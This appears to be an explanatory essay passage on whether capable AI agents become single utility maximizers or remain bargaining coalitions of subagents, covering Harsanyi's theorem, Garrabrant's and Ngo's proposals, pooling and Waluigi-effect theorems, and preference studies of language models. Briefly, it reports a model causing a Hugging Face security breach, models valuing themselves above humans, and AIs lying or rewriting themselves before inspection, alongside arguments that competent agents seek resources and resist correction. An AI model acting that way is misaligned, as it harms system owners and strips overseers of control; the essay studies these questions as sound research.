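The standard account of how maximizers combine is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that a group and all its members satisfy the VNM axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices. Roughly, this is because a 50–50 mixture of two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs, both for the group and for each member. The group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities, and the formula relating them must preserve these halfway values, so it must be linear.

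Ngo thought this left too few options. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get. If Alice gets a share x of one cake and her utility has weight w, the merged agent's utility is

w·x + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

If w is more than one half, the best choice is x = 1 and Alice gets the whole cake. If w is less than one half, Bob does. If w is exactly one half, the total is one half for every x, so the merged agent is indifferent, and even a tiny outside incentive can determine how it divides the cake.

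Alice and Bob might like to toss a coin for the cake, but an expected utility maximizer can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Suppose the merged agent likes giving the cake to Alice at least as much as giving it to Bob. By the independence axiom, this order can't reverse if we mix each option equally with giving the cake to Alice. The first option still gives Alice the cake for certain, and the second becomes the coin toss. So the agent can't prefer the toss to giving Alice the cake.

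Wei Dai had described a similar problem on an older mailing list. One AI's goal is to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and another's is to turn at least 60% of it into staples. A merged AI that maximized a weighted sum of their utilities would pursue only one goal, even if the other was almost as promising, so whichever AI expected to lose out would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational under standard decision theory. A commenter proposed that the two AIs instead toss a coin they both trust and then build a maximizer for the winner's goal. The new agent would satisfy all the axioms because the toss happens before it exists.

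Scott Garrabrant, a researcher known for work on the theory of agents, instead gave up independence. In its simplest form, his rule ranks options by the product of the members' expected utilities. The coin toss gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Giving the whole cake to either of them scores 1 × 0 = 0. The rule favors the coin toss because it averages each member's utility before multiplying. Multiplying first would give 0 for both heads and tails, so the average would also be 0.

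Garrabrant's own example is a married couple choosing where to live. He described their preferences in words, and the numbers here are an illustration.

| Destination | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| California | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the couple choose Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which they would accept, and they must choose a fallback. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 and Bob expects 0.84, for a product of about 0.30. With Boston, Alice expects 0.30 and Bob 0.90, for a product of 0.27. So they choose Atlanta. Bob already does well in most of the possible futures, and it is fair for Alice to get her way in the rest. The chance of California has reversed their preference between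 the other two cities, which violates independence.

A trader might try to exploit the couple by waiting until the job falls through and then charging a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answered that they would refuse, because they stick to the plan they made, or would have made, before they knew about the job. One critic replied that an ordinary utility function also fits the couple if it counts "Bob got the offer" as part of the outcome. This is true, but it rescues the axiom by making it rule out less, which is the kind of redescription Ngo had complained about in 2019.

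### Efficient deals and trustworthy ones

Several commenters thought Ngo's cake example failed under its own assumptions. One pointed out that an agent with linear utility doesn't mind gambling, and would give up a guaranteed amount of cake for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much. Suppose a budget buys ten cakes for whichever of Alice and Bob is cheaper to supply, or eight for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget evenly gives each of them either five cakes or four, an average of 4.5. Spending it all on the cheaper one gives each of them either ten or none, an average of five. Before they know who will be cheaper, both should therefore want a merged agent that spends the whole budget on that person.

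If people value extra cake less the more they have, weighted sums produce compromises without gambling. With square-root utilities and equal weights, the merged agent maximizes √x + √(1 − x), where x is Alice's share. This sum is 1 if one person gets the whole cake and about 1.41 if each gets half, so the agent splits it evenly. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets four-fifths.

Another commenter argued more generally that two merging AIs would reject any deal if some other deal gave both of them more, so they would end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither can do better without the other doing worse. Since they can randomize between deals, the frontier can't bend inwards, and every point on it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The linear cake is an awkward case because its frontier is a straight line. With equal weights, every point on the line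 has the same weighted sum, so maximizing it doesn't single out the middle, and the AIs would need to toss a coin to decide which maximizer to become. The commenter expected realistic frontiers to be curved, which would make the coin unnecessary.

Ngo agreed with the point about linear agents, but thought such deals fail if bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each side gains by misreporting its costs. Someone who learns that they will get no more cake has a strong reason to abandon the deal. Outsiders can also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice's could sell the pair cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them.

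Ngo answered the Pareto argument by considering who holds power. A married couple who divide up their decisions will sometimes act inconsistently because they haven't had time to talk, which puts them below the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by making one of them a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. But the dictator would have little reason to keep doing so, and few people would trust a spouse that much. Countries put up with the inefficiency of democracy for a similar reason. Ngo concluded that agents who can't build whatever merged agent they like need a standard of rationality other than Pareto efficiency.

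The discussion then turned to whether AIs could trust each other more than people do. Under one proposal, an AI would prove what code it runs by letting both sides supervise the construction of its replacement, then hand over its resources and shut down. Ngo thought this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, since nobody could determine an AI's goals by inspecting a neural network they can't interpret. An AI could also change itself before the inspection. For example, if it had threatened to be furious without cake, it could make the threat true to strengthen its bargaining position. Others suggested that a superintelligence could infer another AI's original goals from its history, or that AIs would develop ways to reveal their workings to each other. Ngo doubted the first idea because agents that are better at detecting lies will face others that are better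 at telling them.

The commenters seem right about the cake. Expected-utility maximizers can merge into a single maximizer, tossing a coin first if necessary, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't stop them from sharing. The rest of Ngo's argument concerns trust and foresight, and its strength depends on how well advanced AIs can verify each other's goals and promises.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo proposed that agents who can't guarantee each other's honesty will agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, one in which each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. A familiar example is having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. Subagents might also divide up the types of decision, take turns at random, vote, or let one of them choose whom to put in charge. They would bargain over the procedure because it still works for decisions they can't foresee.

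One commenter objected that incentive compatibility rules out very little. By a standard result called the revelation principle, we can turn a procedure in which people scheme into one in which they are honest, by having the new procedure apply the strategies they would have used. This suggests that incentive compatibility alone can't distinguish a coalition from a crowd, and that the distinction has to come from the specific procedures.

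Another difficulty is that a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo's solution was to choose procedures whose outputs resemble them.

Ngo suggested that subagents combine their beliefs through a prediction market. If an agent instead averages its subagents' forecasts and gives more weight to the confident ones, a subagent can gain by adjusting its forecast in response to the others. In a market, subagents buy bets they think are underpriced and sell those they think are overpriced. Trading also removes inconsistencies such as giving heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance, because subagents can profit by selling bets that pay $1 on each outcome until the prices add up to $1.

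Choosing actions requires a different mechanism from making predictions. Someone can profit from predicting any part of a complicated plan, but someone who wants the plan to happen needs control over all of it. Ngo suggested an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. The winner has to pay its bid, which discourages subagents from overstating a plan's value. A commenter noted that a subagent might still overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later.

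Values are harder, because events never show which values were right. Ngo proposed random-ballot voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Toby Ord and a co-author had suggested the same method for people who are uncertain which moral theory is correct. The method encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. Voting for their favourites gives each an expected value of 0.5. If both value a third option at 0.8, they do better by agreeing to vote for it. But Ngo pointed out that the method also rewards subagents for starting from extreme positions, because others will then concede more.

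Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that maximizers bargaining over how to make decisions would often settle on something like this combination. We could then treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. His main evidence was work by Andrew Critch showing that maximizers with different beliefs should bet their influence over the group on who is right. That work supports the market but not the auction or the vote. Ngo described the proposal as vague and tentative, and asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills.

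### Pooling probability distributions

According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Ngo is interested in how subagents combine into larger agents and how those larger agents change the subagents' values. Su Hyeong Lee, a MATS fellow, worked with him on a mathematical model of how subagents combine. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, an agent favours what it predicts, so its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because language models learn by maximizing the log-probability of their training text.

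Subagents combine by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to one. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. The paper calls a group strictly unanimous if every member benefits.

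With only two outcomes, strict unanimity is impossible. Suppose one agent gives outcome A a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%. With equal weights, the pool gives A about 79%. Both agents favour A, so each gains only if the pool gives A a higher probability than that agent does. The pooled probability always lies between the two agents' probabilities, so the 60% agent gains and the 90% agent loses. When two agents favour different outcomes, both lose.

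With three or more outcomes, everyone can benefit. The paper's construction uses agents that mostly agree but have different second choices. For example, suppose two agents each assign 89.9% probability to a shared favourite, 10% to their own second choice and 0.1% to the other's. The pool assigns about 97.8% to the favourite and about 1.1% to each second choice. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20 because the pool assigns less probability to options that only one of them likes.

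This gain wouldn't give an ordinary maximizer a reason to join the group. By the same measure, either agent would score −0.11 if it left and always chose the shared favourite. On their own, the agents score lower than that only because they pick outcomes at random according to their own probabilities. So the theorem shows when agents that behave like language models benefit from pooling, but not that maximizers would want to join a coalition.

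Lee and colleagues also considered linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. This is equivalent to choosing one member at random and letting it decide alone. Averaging makes the group less certain than its members typically are, and the proof shows that at least one member must lose unless they are all identical. Random-ballot voting works the same way if the members don't bargain first, so the result suggests that Ngo's voting scheme depends heavily on bargaining.

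Some of the theorems concern subagents that are made of smaller subagents. Replacing a subagent with smaller ones whose pooled distribution matches its own leaves the group's behaviour unchanged, as a scale-free theory requires. But even when every member benefits from joining a coalition, a part of one member may lose.

The paper also proves that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. We therefore learn nothing about a system with such a distribution from the fact that it can be described in terms of subagents. This resembles Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Requiring every member to benefit does rule out some systems, including any with only two outcomes and any that treats all outcomes as equally likely.

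The theorems that bear most directly on language models concern the Waluigi effect, in which it can become easier to get the opposite behaviour from a model after developers train it to be helpful. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. In the paper's model, suppose developers increase the weight of a benevolent "Luigi" component while keeping the overall behaviour close to what it was. If the other components that point the same way as Luigi keep their weight, a component that opposes Luigi must gain weight to cancel the change. Developers could avoid this by reducing the weight of the other components that point the same way as Luigi, or by allowing the model's behaviour to change more.

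According to a related theorem, deliberately bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small change in behaviour. This holds if the hostile component gives developers a relevant direction of control that they didn't already have. The comparison leaves out the downsides and risks of bringing the component out. The paper presents these results as a theoretical baseline. In it, "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for parts of the mathematical model, which need not match any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained network.

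The model also leaves out most of what Ngo had proposed earlier in 2025. Its subagents don't lie, trade or vote, and their weights don't come from bargaining. The group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Unlike a maximizer, the group makes outcomes that score higher on this sum more likely instead of always choosing the best one.

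## Whether a coalition becomes a single maximizer (2025–2026)

Shah, Wentworth, Thornley and Ngo have all argued against treating capable AI as a single maximizer with worrying goals, but they reject different assumptions behind that view.

| Critic | What the critic gives up | The kind of agent this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Shah (2018) | No axiom, only the inference from the theorems to goals | Any agent at all, including a robot that only twitches |
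| Wentworth (2019) | Completeness | A committee whose members can each veto a change |
| Thornley (2023) | Completeness | An agent that can't rank some options and remembers what it has turned down |
| Ngo (2025) | Independence | A coalition that may prefer a coin toss to either of its results |

Thornley's agent needs no subagents, since a single mind can have a preferential gap between the egg and the album. Wentworth's construction lets us describe that mind as a committee, but this doesn't mean it contains subagents. So if Thornley is right, capable agents can avoid becoming maximizers, but it doesn't follow that they are coalitions. Ngo's model doesn't depend on Thornley's argument either, because a coalition can have complete preferences. The married couple in Garrabrant's example, for instance, can rank every pair of cities.

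Shah's argument is awkward for Ngo as well as for Yudkowsky. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes a utility function that equals 1 whenever an agent follows its own policy. That function fits a coalition as easily as it fits the twitching robot, so Ngo can't mean that no utility function describes a coalition. He could mean that none does once we restrict what counts as an outcome, for instance to the city where the couple ends up. Or he could be making a claim about internal structure, that the mind really contains parts that bargain.

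Both claims are hard to test. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes attempts to detect goals in AI systems. One well-known behavioural measure gives unintuitive results in odd cases and cannot be computed in others. With methods that look inside the network, it is hard to tell where goal-directedness begins and ends. Finding a coalition would be harder still, since we would need to locate several sets of goals and the boundaries between them. Lee and colleagues' proof that almost any probability distribution can be split into any number of subagents suggests there may be no unique way to make this division.

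### Why subagents might not merge

Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument directly challenges Ngo's model. If subagents do better by signing contracts that turn them into one maximizer, then agents are coalitions only temporarily.

The argument applies most clearly to coalitions in which every member has a veto, because vetoes leave some options unranked. Garrabrant's couple have no missing rankings to fill in. To become a maximizer, they would have to replace their rule with a weighted sum of their utilities, and on the illustrative numbers used earlier, no fixed weights reproduce their choices. Without the job offer, Alice gains 0.3 and Bob loses 0.3 if they move to Atlanta instead of Boston. With an 80% chance of the offer, the fallback city matters only a fifth as often, so both amounts shrink to 0.06. A weighted sum picks the same city in both cases, Atlanta if Alice has more weight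 and Boston if Bob does. The couple's own rule picks Boston without the offer and Atlanta with an 80% chance of it.

Merging would therefore make them decide in advance whose utility counts for more. They would lose nothing by this if they could list every decision they will ever face and agree how likely each one is. They could then bargain once over a complete plan, and some set of weights would fit whatever efficient plan they chose. Without such a list, the weights may turn out to be very unfair to one of them, so they have a reason to keep a rule that adjusts.

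Subagents may also lie about what they know, so Ngo's point about honesty applies to Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract. John lets mushroom become anchovy because he expects anchovy to often become pepperoni. If pepperoni offers are rare, more pizzas stay anchovy, which John likes less than any topping except cheese. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so if he knows more than John about which offers are coming, he has a reason to exaggerate how common pepperoni offers will be.

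The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in 1983, is a general result about such cases. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, when either might value it more. No procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens if both are free to walk away, neither can gain by lying, and nobody else subsidizes the deal. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. The best procedure then produces a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 25 cents more than the seller does, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains.

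Subagents that negotiate a merger could lose some worthwhile deals in the same way. But the theorem assumes that the parties already know their own values when they decide whether to take part. A buyer and a seller who commit before learning their values can, in principle, arrange to make every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that neither party can observe the other's values, and subagents in one mind might share memories or inspect each other far more easily than two companies could. Private information is a good reason to expect merging to be slow or incomplete, but it doesn't show that coalitions are stable, particularly if subagents become better at inspecting each other as the whole agent becomes more capable.

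### Wyeth's objections

Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, challenged Ngo in 2025 after hearing him speak at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Wyeth understood Ngo to be claiming that agents are made of cooperating subagents, that they need subagents to cope with hard domains, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the starting weight for each extra bit of length. It drops the programs that its observations rule out, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. Its defenders treat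 it as a standard that real agents approximate.

Wyeth first argued that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends, and that if any cooperating parts count, a rock might qualify as a coalition of molecules. Ngo answered that the division stops at subagents with very simple jobs, such as picking up a cup. Such a subagent might score 1 if it holds the cup within the next second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. Ngo was willing to call this a utility maximizer, but one with a narrow task and a horizon of about a second. It has no reason to seize resources or to prevent anyone from switching it off next week.

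Wyeth also pointed to useful agents that have no subagents. A basic chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote. MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI, keeps its beliefs about the world entirely separate from the reward it seeks. It learned several simple games from scratch, including a small version of Pac-Man.

These examples refute the claim that every agent is a coalition. They are weaker evidence against the claim that agents need subagents in domains where they must invent new concepts. A chess engine never has to invent any, and MC-AIXI-CTW chooses among a fixed family of hypotheses, which predict the next observation from the most recent ones. Ngo wants subagents because an agent's different ways of understanding the world may not fit into one framework. If one part of an agent comes up with a clever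 and convoluted plan, he wants another part to be able to object that such plans usually fail, even if that second part can't follow the details. Merging the two parts might lose what the second one knew. He compared this to uniting political factions, which usually means ignoring something that one of them cared about.

Wyeth agreed that useful agents may contain subagents, but expected strong optimization to turn them into mere components. His example was the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that work together so well that a casual observer takes it for a single jellyfish. Some of the organisms form the float, some the stinging tentacles and some the digestive system, and none can survive alone. Wyeth thought the subagents of a highly optimized agent would be just as specialized, and that the whole agent would maximize expected utility.

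A commenter on Shah's post had similarly predicted that a goal-directed part of an AI would tend to purge the rest. Shah thought this sounded right, but said that proving the goal-directed part wins would require assumptions about the other parts. Wyeth's argument has the same gap. The organisms in a man o' war have little to gain from competing because they live and reproduce together, and it isn't obvious that an AI's subagents would have as little to gain.

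Wyeth argued that even a real coalition, such as one that follows Garrabrant's rule, would be unstable because its subagents could pick a leader at random. After the draw, the agent has one utility function and satisfies the VNM axioms. Ngo replied that this is "very far from the Pareto frontier". He is right whenever a good compromise exists and the random leader ignores the subagents who lost the draw. But the subagents could appoint a leader that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, and it would choose the compromise. This version of Wyeth's objection is stronger, and to answer it Ngo has to rely on his arguments about trust and foresight.

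Ngo accepted that coalitions can collapse, as countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but thought countries that do tend to lose out to those that don't. Another commenter found this comparison discouraging, because democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century and dictators may do better once AI can replace most workers.

Ngo conceded that coalitional agents and agents like AIXI converge "in the limit of optimality". But he claimed that short of that limit, coalitions describe realistic agents much better, including significantly superhuman ones. He explained this with Stockfish, a chess engine that will make moves that violate every rule of thumb because it has calculated far enough ahead to verify that they work. An agent with that much foresight doesn't need to check its plans against heuristics. Ngo thought AIXI would become relevant again only when agents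 could plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which he placed well beyond superintelligence.

They still disagree about where the limit begins to matter, and neither had a way to calculate it. Ngo also disagrees on this with Yudkowsky, who predicted only that a superintelligence would have no violations that humans could spot. Ngo's model is useful for forecasting only if a superintelligent coalition's behaviour would still differ noticeably from a maximizer's.

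Wyeth asked whether Ngo's claim was then only about structure, since a good coalition would act approximately like an agent with ordinary beliefs and goals. Wyeth said he would find that claim plausible. Ngo disagreed because he thought nobody knows what it means to approximate such an agent in a realistic setting when our models of such agents can't learn new concepts.

AIXI's guarantees hold only if the true explanation of the world is among the hypotheses it considers. Wyeth later became less confident that a real agent, which is a small part of the world it is trying to understand, could ever meet this condition. He concluded that Bayesian reasoning may not be a complete theory of intelligence, but was still not convinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

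He had also argued that successful machine learning systems don't look like coalitions, and gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of a design that wasn't worthwhile. Many leading language models now use that design, which undermines his example but doesn't help Ngo's case much. The "experts" are blocks of a network, and a learned switch selects which of them process each piece of text. A single training objective shapes them all, so no bargaining between them is needed.

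### Training that grades outcomes

A developer can train a network without the consent of the network's subagents. Training adjusts every part of the network at once, so private information and broken promises may not hinder it as they would a negotiation. Thornley had already accepted that the contract argument works when a far-sighted designer or training process sets an agent's preferences. Whether the network becomes a single maximizer would then depend on what training rewards.

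In a 2026 comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that Shah had missed how the coherence argument works. He said that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles, and that evolution does the same to animals. An agent could in principle prefer histories that contain circular trades, but he wrote that such training "would crush out infinite preferences over histories".

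Yudkowsky gave as an example a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that one of its models had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Yudkowsky argued that an AI with many arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too incoherent to carry out the hack.

Another commenter replied that the argument has two premises, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist correction. Shah's point was that the conclusion needs both. The commenter agreed that training can supply the first, and that developers already grade outcomes, for instance by rewarding a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. But this is a fact about training that no coherence theorem establishes. Defining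 coherence as skill at bringing about future outcomes would also supply the premise, but would make the argument partly circular.

The reply seems right about the logic, and Yudkowsky seems right about what outcome-based training does. Shah himself became more confident that powerful AI would be goal-directed when he began to think that reinforcement learning with large neural networks might be enough to produce it, though he still didn't think this was clear. The commenter also expected future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought the lack of a proof mattered for safety because developers might be able to train an AI to care about something else as well.

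In Ngo's view, the effect of such training depends on how much time or other resources the bargaining uses. Training will tend to remove wasteful internal disputes because they lower a coalition's grades. But a coalition that settles its disputes efficiently gets the same grade as a single maximizer, so the grade doesn't favor either one.

Training also corrects only the inconsistencies that hurt performance in the situations it includes. Suppose a model learns to value speed highly in one kind of task and caution highly in another. If no task makes it trade the two off, training may never penalize it for valuing them inconsistently. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to look for such flaws and fix them, but Ngo and his critics disagree about whether they would do so by merging their goals or by bargaining over them.

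### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to test how closely existing models' preferences fit a single utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions and asked which they preferred, allowing only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

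The researchers then fitted a utility to every outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μₓ with a spread σₓ, which gives

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. Two outcomes with the same average each win half the time. Coherence here means that one set of these numbers accounts for a model's choices across many pairs.

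By this measure, larger and more capable models were more coherent. They chose more decisively, and the largest models' preferences among three outcomes formed a loop less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model answering at random. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and found some disturbing ones, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

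This is evidence that language models answer more consistently as they scale, and it goes against the idea that they have no meaningful preferences. But it is weaker evidence against Thornley or Ngo, because the models had to answer A or B. Wentworth's pizza agent shows that it lacks a preference between two options by refusing to trade either one for the other, which these models could not do.

Forced choices could still reveal some preferential gaps. Suppose a model picks the egg over the album half the time, and still does so when the egg comes with a dollar, but always picks the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. The kind of utilities the researchers fitted can't produce this pattern, because if both versions of the egg tie with the album, all three have the same average utility, and the two versions should tie with each other. Random choices like these would also create a loop a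 quarter of the time, so the low rate of loops suggests that such cases were rare among the outcomes tested. It can't rule out a model that fills its gaps by habit, for example by always choosing the album. Such a model appears to have complete preferences, much as Petersen's hungry and thirsty mule appears to prefer hay once it has set off.

Thornley's policy also concerns sequences of choices in which an agent remembers the options it has turned down. A model that gets each question in a new conversation has no earlier choices to remember.

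A coalition might be even harder to detect. If its subagents always maximize the same weighted sum, it makes exactly the same choices as a single maximizer. If they follow Garrabrant's rule, the coalition should sometimes prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Researchers could in principle detect this by asking about lotteries, but only if the lotteries involve outcomes that the subagents disagree about. A good average fit over many lotteries could hide a few such cases.

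*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, measures something different, though its results seem to point the other way. The researchers gave models the same task repeatedly and divided their errors into bias (mistakes that recur in the same direction) and variance (mistakes that change between attempts). They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent. The researchers also trained networks to imitate an optimizer step by step, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger.

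This measure is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias contributes 8 units of error and variance contributes 2, incoherence is 20%. A better model with 1 unit of each has an incoherence of 50%, although its total error is a fifth as large and its answers vary less between attempts. The measure also doesn't test whether preferences are consistent. A model with perfectly consistent preferences could fail unpredictably because the task is hard, and a model made of subagents could repeat the same mistake because they always reach the same bad compromise. Language models can therefore become more coherent in Mazeika and colleagues' sense while their remaining errors become less coherent by this measure, and neither trend shows whether a model contains one set of goals or several.
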